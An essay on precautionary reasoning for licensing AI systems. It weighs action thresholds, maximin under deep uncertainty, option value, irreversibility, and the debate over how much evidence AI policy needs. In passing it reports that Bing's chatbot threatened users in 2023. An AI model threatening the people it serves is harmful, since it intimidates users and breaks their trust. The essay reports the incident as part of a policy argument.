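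That seems a better reason to improve the reports than to give up on Jeffrey's division of labour. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, complain that if one set of assumptions gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 and another gives 1 in 10,000, most agencies will use the second even when it is much less likely to be accurate. If the threshold for action is 1 in 20,000, an agency using the inflated estimate would step in when the more accurate one falls below the threshold. The threshold already reflects how bad the harm would be, so an agency that also inflates the probability counts the severity twice.

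Steel reports that the most common objection to Rudner's argument concerns the word "accept". Rudner seems to treat accepting a hypothesis as deciding to act as if it were true, but a person can believe something without acting on it, or act without believing. Jeffrey illustrated acting without believing with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates urges people to seek knowledge even though they may never find it. Jeffrey counted knowledge as a gain of 1,000 and wasted effort as a loss of 1, and found that the search was worthwhile even if the probability of success was as low as 0.001. Socrates can therefore commit himself to the search without believing that it will succeed.

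This objection does little to help the counsel, because a licensing agency has to go beyond estimating a probability and either grant or refuse the licence. Jeffrey himself expected the doctor and the vet to set thresholds by what was at stake, so he and Rudner disagree mainly about whose job that is. American law has sometimes given that job to the regulator. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 1976 case about lead in petrol, the D.C. Circuit read a precautionary statute as allowing the agency's head to assess the risk and, if it was significant, to act before the harm occurred. The court accepted that decisions at the frontier of science must rest more on policy and less on facts alone.

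### Needless restriction is a mistake too

The formula does not inherently favour restriction. Below the action threshold, taking the precaution has a greater expected loss than not taking it, so the agency makes a mistake by taking it. The formula also applies to evidence that supports acting *against* someone. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, consider an employer who uses an AI system to predict which applicants will stay in a job and rejects those with low scores as lacking diligence. They argue that the seriousness of the consequences should help determine how strong the evidence must be before an institution relies on such a claim. In their case, severity raises the standard because the mistake they fear is acting on a false claim.

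C should also include the average loss from going without a plague vaccine that a delayed AI system might have designed. Opponents of the licensing rule would have to estimate the probability of that loss as carefully as supporters estimate theirs.

False alarms also make people less likely to respond to later warnings, a harm that is easy to leave out of C. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply the cost-loss model to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run up the hill each lose an hour's work, worth $60 in all, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though as many as nine in ten of his warnings might be false. But the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

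Roulston and Smith then let the public's response depend on how often warnings turn out to be false. In their simplest version, the share of people who respond equals the probability at which forecasters issue a warning, and the best threshold is about 58 percent, however cheap the precaution. Britain's severe weather service used 60 percent for its early warnings. The result weakens for rare events. If the public is very impatient with false alarms, Roulston and Smith find that raising the threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5 percent, because people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which forecasters can seldom give.

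Unlike the boy who cried wolf, the AI agency can fine a company that ignores it, but it depends on legislators for its powers. If it acts whenever the chance of disaster reaches 0.1 percent, about 999 of every 1,000 actions it takes at that level will be false alarms, and legislators may take away its powers before it prevents a disaster.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The table of Bayes factors uses a prior of 1 in 100,000 for every loss. If larger alleged harms are less likely to be real, they may not need less evidence than smaller ones. With a prior of 1 in 10 million, the loss of 1,000 needs a Bayes factor of about 10,000, roughly the same as the loss of 10. The table also fixes the cost of the precaution at 1. If guarding against the loss of 1,000 takes a drastic measure that costs 100, the threshold returns to 10 percent and the Bayes factor to about 11,000, even with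 the original prior.

Page was ready to act on a reasonable doubt partly because he had in mind products that people can easily give up or replace, such as food colouring and the propellants in spray cans. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* adds three conditions for cautious estimates to protect people in general: missing a danger must be far worse than raising a false alarm, the effort must not take much away from other good uses, and removing the suspect product must not create serious new risks. Useful AI systems fit these conditions less well than food colouring does. Nothing could readily replace what the 20,000 patients would lose, and a hospital that loses access to one system may turn to a worse one.

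The same chapter points out that few real decisions are as stark as Page's choice between safe and hazardous. Officials usually set a limit on exposure, and if it is slightly too high or too low, the extra harm and the savings largely cancel out. An AI agency could make either mistake less serious through similar adjustments, such as a shorter review or a release to a few hospitals first. The chapter warns, however, that this reasoning may fail for biotechnology and climate change. It may also fail for loss of control over AI, if a system allowed under a slightly lax rule can do as much damage as one subject to no rule at all.

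## Worst-case reasoning when no probability can be given

An agency can use the action threshold only if it has a probability to compare with it. The counsel might say that the nine specialists' guesses do not supply one. The head of licensing could accept this and argue instead that, if nobody knows how likely the disaster is, the agency should ask how badly each option could turn out and avoid the one that could turn out worst.

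The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that uncertainty that cannot be given a probability is different from measurable risk. John Maynard Keynes similarly thought that the price of copper twenty years ahead was uncertain in this sense, because there was no scientific basis for calculating its probability, but that a game of roulette was not. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) uses the term *Knightian uncertainty* for situations in which people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, and *ignorance* for situations in which they cannot even identify the outcomes.

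Sometimes people know a range but nothing more, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. The range may be enough to make a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Likewise, if the AI agency trusts the specialists' range of 1 to 50 percent, it needn't choose a figure within it, because the whole range is above 0.2 percent, the licensing rule's threshold for a disaster that kills 10 million people. The decision is hard when the range extends to both sides of the threshold, or when the counsel is right that the specialists' guesses do not establish any range.

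One old suggestion for cases where no probability can be given is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein objects that people who know nothing about the probabilities have no more reason to think them equal than to think anything else. The probability assigned to disaster also depends on how one lists the possibilities. If an agency lists "disaster" and "no disaster", the chance of disaster is one half. If it lists "disaster through misuse", "disaster through loss of control" and "no disaster", the chance is two thirds.

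### Maximin and the conditions for using it

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, avoids the problem by ignoring probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's 2006 paper *A Core Precautionary Principle* illustrates the rule with two options. Under the first, you will either receive $100 or be shot. Under the second, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin recommends the second because a slap on the wrist is less bad than being shot. Sunstein points out that the first option might be better if the chance of being shot were one in ten million, so the example depends on having no idea of the odds.

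Gardiner took his conditions for using maximin from John Rawls, who had imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. Rawls thought that maximin was usually a poor rule, but that it made sense in situations with three features:

1. The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has good reason to distrust them.
2. The chooser cares very little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin would secure.
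3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Gardiner's "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle" recommends precautions against the worst case when all three conditions hold. In his example, the second condition requires that the extra $50 hardly matter to you. He argued that climate change meets the conditions, partly because the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions. *There is no core to precaution*, which contains the model of navigation, was a reply to his paper.

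Real decisions are seldom as clearly defined as the one Rawls described. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, object that in a thought experiment Rawls could stipulate a single chooser, two well-defined options and complete ignorance of the odds. Climate policy has many choosers, and nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like or how to build one in time. Steigleder et al. add that the remedies may carry catastrophic risks of their own.

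### Which threats are realistic

Gardiner added a requirement that the threats be realistic. Without it, the agency would have to guard against every disaster anyone could imagine. But the requirement seems to conflict with the first condition, because calling a threat unrealistic means judging its probability to be very low, which one can't do if no probabilities are available.

Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, resolves the conflict by interpreting the first condition as saying that probabilities are unclear, rather than absent. Any evidence good enough to show that a disaster is a real possibility would also support some rough probability, even if the range were too wide to be of much use. He suggests several ways to judge whether a possibility is real:

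- whether scientists understand a mechanism that could produce it;
- whether independent lines of evidence support it;
- how many experts agree, and how good their reasons are;
- whether the system in question is likely to produce surprises;
- whether anything similar has happened before.

Hopster lets a threat's severity lower the standard of proof only after the threat has passed this test. He gives the example of people who fear that 5G networks will damage their health. The harm they allege is enormous, but it has no credible scientific basis, so its size is irrelevant. This gives the lower-proof view a minimum standard of evidence that severity cannot reduce. An engineered plague would do better on Hopster's list than loss of control would, because plagues have happened before and biologists understand how they spread.

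Once a range of probabilities counts as realistic, Hopster would have officials focus on its upper end. If a catastrophe has a probability somewhere between 0.001 and 10 percent, they should treat 10 percent as the realistic worst case. For the AI agency, the figure would be 50 percent, the estimate of the most pessimistic of the nine specialists. Hopster's partial safeguard against letting one specialist determine the figure is to multiply an estimate by the probability that the reasoning behind it is sound. If the agency thought there was a one in ten chance that this specialist's reasoning was sound, and no chance of the disaster otherwise, her 50 percent would become 5 percent.

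J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson had argued that shaky evidence should make people more careful, not less as this multiplication implies, because things might turn out even worse than the estimate. Hopster replies that this is true only while the worst case is not yet settled. Suppose scientists first predict that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century, then decide that their models might be wrong and raise the limit to two. Their doubts justify more caution. But once they have settled on two metres as the worst realistic outcome, weaker evidence for it makes it less worth guarding against.

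### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein discusses four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, starting with the one he considers weakest, that the argument is trivial. Anyone who could pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe should obviously do so, but real disputes arise because precautions are burdensome. Preventing the worst case in a pandemic, for example, might mean keeping everyone at home indefinitely. Sunstein largely accepts the objection and concludes that the interesting question is whether to follow maximin when doing so is burdensome. Anyone who thinks we should has to give up Rawls's second condition.

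Economists objected to Rawls that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 percent chance of something terrible. The other offers a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Under maximin, one should choose the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein answers that the example supplies probabilities, while the case for maximin assumes that there are none. He concedes that the objection has some force under bounded uncertainty. If a terrible outcome has a probability between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, an unqualified maximin rule would still require regulators to eliminate that risk, whatever the cost.

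Other economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that Knightian uncertainty exists. They argued that people's choices show how likely they think things are, so we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to everything. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that the dogs still wouldn't know the real odds. Similarly, if someone bets on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of blue and green balls, nobody can learn those proportions from the bet.

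The objection Sunstein finds strongest is that regulators rarely face uncertainty so deep that they can't give any probability. They have long records for food safety and air pollution, and elsewhere they can often give a range, such as 1 to 5 percent. He agrees, but thinks that some exotic cases have already arisen. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering.

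### What goes with the worst case

Maximin survives these objections, but that doesn't make it a good rule for every uncertain choice. Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. Someone following maximin would choose the first. That may be sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large.

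In Sunstein's regulatory example, allowing a new technology rather than banning it would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million a year at worst. Maximin recommends the ban because it avoids the possible $10 million loss. But a government can easily absorb a loss of that size. Sunstein suggests that it might instead use *maximax*, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome, and allow the technology.

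Another rule, *minimax regret*, also disagrees with maximin here. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any option would have given in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose, in Sunstein's first example, that the same circumstances would make both options go well or both go badly.

| | Things go well | Things go badly | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
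|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 (regret 5) | −5 (regret 0) | −5 | 5 |
| Second option | 15 (regret 0) | −6 (regret 1) | −6 | 1 |

Maximin selects the first option and minimax regret the second. A government that banned the new technology might regret losing $2 billion a year, while one that allowed it could regret at most $10 million a year. Under minimax regret, the government should therefore allow it.

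The two rules could also give different answers about AI. Suppose that licensing a system would lead either to 10 million deaths or to a medical breakthrough that saves 15 million people, while refusing the licence would change nothing. Maximin requires refusing the licence, but minimax regret requires granting it, because the greatest possible regret is 15 million lives after refusing and 10 million after granting. Sunstein calls such best cases "miracles" and warns that eliminating a worst case may eliminate them too. If the worst case were extinction, however, minimax regret would require granting the licence only if the breakthrough were worth more than the lives of everyone alive.

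Following maximin repeatedly can also exhaust a budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90 percent likely. If it spends its whole budget on one or two of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are almost certain.

Even so, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it", which is rather relaxed given his warnings about the downsides of precautions.

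### Testing AI against the conditions

Tokson argues that AI is a prime case for maximin because it creates a substantial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify precisely. He thinks maximin favours meaningful regulation now over waiting for better estimates. He had earlier co-written *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with two other law professors, Arbel and Lin. Arbel argues that AI regulation should be precautionary, possibly using maximin, and should include licensing and review before release.

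Rawls's first condition for using maximin is that reliable probabilities are missing. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about extinction forecasts support the view that this condition is met. Tokson's position counts against that view, because he thinks experts can use past events to estimate the danger. If those estimates are good enough to use, the agency can compare them with the action threshold and doesn't need maximin.

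Mass death meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. But the precaution must also have a better worst outcome than the alternative, and a licensing rule may not. If the review misses a dangerous system, 10 million people could die in addition to the 20,000 patients whose medicines came late. The worst outcome is then slightly worse with the rule than without it, so strict maximin recommends having no rule. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, raises a similar problem about pandemics, where every policy leaves some chance of the worst case and maximin therefore cannot guide the choice. Tokson writes of regulation that *reduces* a catastrophic risk, but maximin ignores probabilities, so making an outcome less likely does not change what it recommends. The head of licensing could reply that a disaster under her rule would be too unlikely to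 count as realistic, but she would then need evidence about probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

The hardest condition to meet is caring little about the forgone gains. The licensing rule would lead to 20,000 deaths, and Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Tokson himself accepts that regulation might be unjustified if AI's uncertain benefits outweighed its uncertain harms. Moreover, people in Rawls's situation give up only their own gains, whereas the agency would be giving up the patients' medicines and cannot decide for them that they hardly care.

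Whether AI meets this condition therefore depends on the measure. Basic safety requirements, like those in the California bill that Tokson supports, might delay useful systems only slightly, while a long ban could mean losing large benefits. Maximin therefore gives the head of licensing a better argument for basic safety requirements than for a long ban.

Uncertainty can also be a reason for lighter regulation. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that regulation based on managing known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee. She thinks that some harm is inevitable as society learns about AI, and that rules should address particular uses rather than the technology in general. Her argument is strongest for harms that nobody has yet imagined, so it is weaker for the harms that the nine specialists have described.

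### The case for using numbers anyway

Phillips-Robins rejects the idea of making policy without probabilities. Officials have to choose, even if they choose to do nothing, and he argues that every choice is an implicit bet on how costs and benefits will turn out. He compares them to a person at a kerb, who must either cross or wait. He thinks the specialists' biases are a reason to improve their estimates, and that a rule such as maximin is just as open to bias.

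His argument proves less than he wants. If the agency imposes the licensing rule, an observer may infer that it acted as if the chance of disaster were above 0.2 percent. But the observer gets that figure from the decision, so the agency cannot use it to make the decision.

Phillips-Robins is more convincing about how hard it is in practice to avoid numbers. He imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious long-term problem that the trials missed, which could harm millions. Maximin would rule out the drug, even though the expected number of people harmed is only fifty if the problem would affect five million. Sunstein could reply that maximin doesn't apply here because the example includes a probability. But limiting maximin to realistic threats also requires probabilities. Phillips-Robins suggests that a 0.01 percent risk of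 a nuclear accident might be acceptable while a 0.001 percent risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not. Anyone who sets different limits for different dangers needs numbers, and he thinks they might as well use those numbers in a cost-benefit analysis.

Hopster thinks such an analysis fails where it is most needed. If analysts include a catastrophe whose probability is very unclear, they cannot give a precise recommendation. If they leave it out, they ignore the most important danger. If they use a best guess, they claim a precision they do not have.

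Phillips-Robins does not want agencies to trust the calculation completely either. Extreme events can be far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the American S&P 500 share index was 50.3 percent, while the maximum expected from a bell curve was about 16 percent. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, on certain assumptions, such extremes make the expected loss from climate change infinite, so that society should spend almost everything it has on prevention. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to start with numbers and add a convincing case in words. For the AI agency, this would mean publishing the specialists' range, showing which figures would justify the rule, and explaining how the disaster could happen, which the counsel has been asking for from the beginning.

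Formal work also gives defenders of precautionary rules little reason to appeal to severe uncertainty. Peterson proved that some precise versions of the principle contradict ordinary standards of good choice, and critics replied that his proofs did not cover severe uncertainty. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends the proofs to cases in which people can compare only some probabilities and cannot put numbers on them. One rule he tests treats two options as equally permissible if catastrophe is equally likely under both. Suppose two licensing schemes carry the same chance of disaster, but one is more likely to get medicines to patients early. The rule permits either scheme, although common sense requires the one that is better for patients. Stewart acknowledges that a defender could drop that part of the rule, but he proves a similar result for a version without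 it.

### Disliking unknown odds and disliking bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two reasons a person may focus on bad outcomes. *Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of unknown probabilities, which leads someone to decide as if the odds were unfavourable. *Risk avoidance* means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, illustrates risk avoidance and ambiguity aversion with a trip to the beach, which is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot. If the chances are 20, 40 and 40 percent, the trip is worth 4 on average. A risk-avoidant person accepts those chances but gives the better outcomes less weight, and with one set of weights values the trip at 3.12. Ambiguity aversion matters when a person has two forecasts and does not know which to believe.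 If the trip is worth 4.7 on average under the warmer forecast and 3.3 under the colder one, someone with the strongest aversion to ambiguity will value it at 3.3.

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that risk avoidance provides the better foundation for the precautionary principle. A climate policy example from Buchak's *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) helps to show why. For people in the future, an industrious policy has a 5 percent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95 percent chance of an outcome worth 500. A cautious policy has a 1 percent chance of the same disaster and a 99 percent chance of an outcome worth 0. Maximin ranks the two policies equally because they have the same worst outcome. The industrious policy is worth −25 on average and the cautious one −100, so someone who goes by averages will choose the industrious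 one. Buchak then considers a person who gives the worst 1 percent of outcomes 2.5 percent of the weight, and the worst 5 percent about 12 percent. For that person, the industrious policy is worth about −764 and the cautious one about −248, so the cautious one is clearly better.

Unlike maximin, this approach takes account of the benefits that precautions give up. Even this risk-avoidant person would choose the industrious policy if its good outcome were worth more than about 1,090 instead of 500. Someone who goes by averages would choose it if that outcome were worth more than about 421.

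With the same weights, a small chance of disaster counts about 2.5 times as much as normal, which lowers the AI agency's threshold for the licensing rule from 0.2 percent to about 0.08 percent. The head of licensing could defend that lower standard of proof without claiming that the odds are unknowable. It would still apply if better research established the odds, whereas an argument from ambiguity aversion would not.

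The agency would have to justify using such weights on other people's behalf. Buchak argues that anyone who chooses for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. For example, a driver who discovers that the seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late. Maximin would be too cautious even by this standard, because it gives good outcomes no weight. The seat-belt example fits the AI licence less well, because a delay would be fatal for some of the patients.

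## Irreversible harm, delay and learning

The head of licensing is asking for a year's delay. She believes that nobody could undo the release of a dangerous system, and that the agency will know more in a year. Her case for delay depends on both beliefs. If the company could withdraw the system at the first sign of trouble, the agency could let people use it and watch what happened. If the agency learned nothing during the year, it would face the same decision at the end of it.

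Irreversibility is separate from severity. If a leak from the chemical plant makes 400 people ill for a week and they all recover, the harm is fairly severe but reversible. If the leak wipes out a snail that lives only in that river, the harm is irreversible, though few people in the town may notice. The Rio wording covers "serious or irreversible damage", so either kind would be enough to trigger it.

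Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. Even an afternoon of tennis uses up working hours that can't be recovered. He identifies two more useful meanings. For environmental economists, an irreversible loss takes away a choice people might later want to make. Environmental ethicists mean the loss of something distinctive, such as a species, that other goods cannot replace even if its value is finite. Only the economists' meaning directly supports spending extra now to keep choices open, and the case for delay depends on that meaning.

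How far a company can reverse an AI release depends partly on how it releases the system. It can switch off a system that runs on its own computers, but Bengio and colleagues note that it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Even when a company can switch a system off, doing so would not undo a plague that the system had already helped someone start.

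### Paying to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the prospect of learning changes how one should judge an irreversible project. A government that floods a valley for a dam cannot act on what it later learns about the valley's worth, while one that waits can still build the dam. A calculation that uses only today's average estimates leaves out this difference and so makes too many irreversible projects look worthwhile. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called *option value*. Sunstein compares it to buying land that contains gold too expensive to mine. The buyer may never dig, but can do so if the cost falls.

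Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned this into an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators should buy an "option" to prevent a harm later if it is irreversible and they do not know how large or likely it is. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes buying the option as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. The premium may be money or the burden of the precaution itself.

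To see how much the option is worth, suppose that an AI system has a probability p of being dangerous. Deploying it gains 10 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous. Delaying loses 2 but lets the agency run a perfect test, after which it deploys the system only if it is safe.

| Choice | System is safe | System is dangerous | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | −1,000 | 10 − 1,010p |
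| Delay, test, then decide | 8 | −2 | 8 − 10p |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delay is better than deploying now when 1,000p is greater than 2, or when p is above 0.2 percent. This is the action threshold C/L again, with a cost of 2 and a loss of 1,000. Without the test, the agency should deploy whenever p is below about 1 percent. If p is 0.5 percent, deploying now is worth 4.95 on average, while delaying is worth 7.95. Delay remains the best choice until p reaches 80 percent, when the system is so unlikely to pass that the test is no longer worth its cost.

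Now suppose the agency learns nothing during the delay. If p is below 1 percent, the agency will deploy the system anyway and will have lost 2. If p is above 1 percent, it should not deploy the system either now or in a year. Anyone who proposes waiting should therefore explain what people will learn in the meantime or how they will use the time to make the system safer. For example, if a year's engineering reduced p from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, the delay would be worth about 7 even without a test.

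A poor test may be no better than no test. The test described earlier catches only 20 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. If p is the probability of danger, waiting for this test is worth 7.5 − 809.5p on average. Waiting is better than deploying now only if p is above about 1.25 percent, and at that level not deploying at all is better than either. So if waiting lowers the payoff by 2, the agency should not wait for this test at any value of p.

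Irreversibility matters just as much to the result. Suppose a dangerous system would still cause a loss of 1,000 if nobody intervened, but the company can withdraw it early and limit the loss to 5. Deploying now is worth 10 − 15p, which is better than waiting for the perfect test unless p is above 40 percent. Without early withdrawal, the same potential harm justifies a delay at 0.2 percent.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

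Some facts about a technology emerge only when people use it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns both as time passes and as it scales up a technology. The technology is either good or bad for society, and the firm cannot scale it back down. The firm may gain more than society does if the technology is good, or suffer less if it is bad, so it tends to scale up too fast. A regulator caps the scale at each date and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

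Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately learns and for any difference between its interests and society's that the model allows. A firm with a bias towards speed will stay below the cap only if it has learned something discouraging or wants to wait for news, and in either case its restraint also serves society. But the proof assumes that the regulator starts with a probability that the technology is harmful, which the counsel says the agency lacks.

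An earlier paper by the same economists, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), supports a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation. They compare this policy to "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out new products on a small scale under supervision.

According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, OpenAI at first gave its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so that officials could assess what it could do. The public release followed on 9 July 2026. The restriction slowed the release without halting it, so the partners' use could provide information that a complete halt would not have.

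### Holding back the regulation

The counsel can also appeal to option value, but he wants the agency to wait rather than the company. In the case of climate change, Sunstein describes this choice as one between "act, then learn", which means cutting emissions before the science is settled, and "wait and learn", which means letting them continue during the research. Sunstein also warns that regulation can cause irreversible harm of its own. The 20,000 deaths during the agency's review of the system cannot be undone if the agency later decides that the review was unnecessary.

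Suppose a permanent rule would cost 20 and, if a suspected danger is real, would prevent a disaster costing 1,000. A year's research would show for certain whether the danger is real, but if it is, there is a one in ten chance that the disaster will happen before the research ends. Imposing the rule now costs 20. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real, and 118 on average if it is (a tenth of 1,000 plus nine-tenths of 20). The agency should therefore wait unless the chance that the danger is real is above about 17 percent. If it ignored the research, it would impose the rule at 2 percent, where the expected loss from the disaster equals the cost of the rule. In this example, the prospect of learning *raises* the standard of proof for regulation from 2 percent to about 17 percent.

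The result changes if the agency can repeal the rule after a year at a total cost of 2. Acting at once then costs 2 if the danger is not real and 20 if it is. If the research can continue under the rule, acting at once is better than waiting whenever p is above 2 percent. A temporary rule thus needs far less evidence than a permanent one. The head of licensing would strengthen her case by giving her rule an expiry date, as long as she could persuade the counsel that it would expire.

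The harm from waiting also depends on how quickly the danger grows. Sunstein mentions a 2000 finding by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that very little would be lost by postponing emissions cuts for ten years, though he adds that fewer people held this view every year. Greenhouse gases build up over decades, whereas an agency that waited ten years to regulate AI would be dealing with very different systems by the end.

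The "evidence dilemma" arises partly because AI can change faster than researchers can study it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before, so a careful study of the earlier agents would already have been out of date. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Developers have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. The evidence is also uneven. There is solid data on AI-generated media and cybersecurity, but the evidence on the dangers of abilities that AI may gain later comes mostly from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

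Bengio et al. describe a case in which companies acted without conclusive evidence, though the paper does not recommend a policy. In 2025, several developers' tests could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so the developers released the models with additional safeguards. Such safeguards are fairly easy to adjust later, which suits a company that expects to learn more.

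### Whether to demand evidence or go and get it

Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who both helped write that report, disagree about how much evidence regulation needs. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and sixteen colleagues, including Narayanan, argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that the risks used to justify "highly committal" measures "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They asked for a classification of the ways AI could cause harm and for research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do without it. They also asked for a classification of possible policies and a blueprint for which ones would suit which conditions.

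This view requires more proof for heavy measures, not for grave harms. If "highly committal" means hard to undo, the example of the permanent rule supports this view. The blueprint would also make waiting more useful, since a government that has already decided how to respond to a given finding can act on it sooner.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can stop anyone from gathering it. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. There is also little direct evidence of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. Casper et al. note that the nine successful launches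 before the *Challenger* explosion led engineers to neglect safety warnings about the tenth.

Casper et al. distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. They think the same uncertainty is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules would produce the missing information. Their fifteen goals for process regulation include registering advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess them, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Some jurisdictions have begun to require such disclosures.

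The worked example shows why this is a good argument, since a delay is worth 2 only if somebody runs the test, and the agency cannot run it without access to the system. If the counsel says he would act on better evidence but opposes any rule that would produce it, nobody would learn anything from the delay he is proposing.

Whether a rule governs process or substance doesn't settle how burdensome it is, though. Registration, the example Casper et al. use when they call the downside negligible, may require little more than paperwork. But an outside assessment that a company must complete before release could take a year, which would delay medicines just as the licensing rule does. Casper et al. answer that leading developers have already promised to do even the most burdensome things on the list, but this is less reassuring for a small developer that has made no such promise.

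Casper et al. also compare calls for more evidence about AI to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and complain that five of Bommasani's co-authors had company ties that their article did not list. The article should have listed those ties, but its argument about committal policy doesn't depend on who makes it. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Casper et al. acknowledge that the earlier article calls for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, but object that it gives regulators no particular role in making these happen.

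### Models that reach different answers

Several economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how quickly society should adopt a dangerous but useful technology. Their answers range from gradual adoption to launching almost at once, mainly because they make different assumptions about what society gains and loses by waiting.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), assume that a new technology raises productivity growth but may cause a disaster, and that society learns more about this danger over time. If the disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later, as confidence in its safety grows. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a faster-growing technology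 should be adopted more slowly, because its growth also increases the damage a disaster would do. Firms that do not bear all of the damage will adopt it too quickly.

Koh and Sanguanmoo classify this as a model of learning by waiting. That assumption favours caution, because society gets its information however little it uses the technology. If people learn about AI's dangers mainly by using it, slow adoption also slows learning.

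In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones leaves learning out by assuming that society knows the risk from the start. Society must choose how long to run the technology. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. Continuing is worthwhile until that figure reaches ten, the ratio of the 10 percent gain to the 1 percent risk.

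As people get richer, they value life more relative to consumption. How quickly this happens depends on a number called γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

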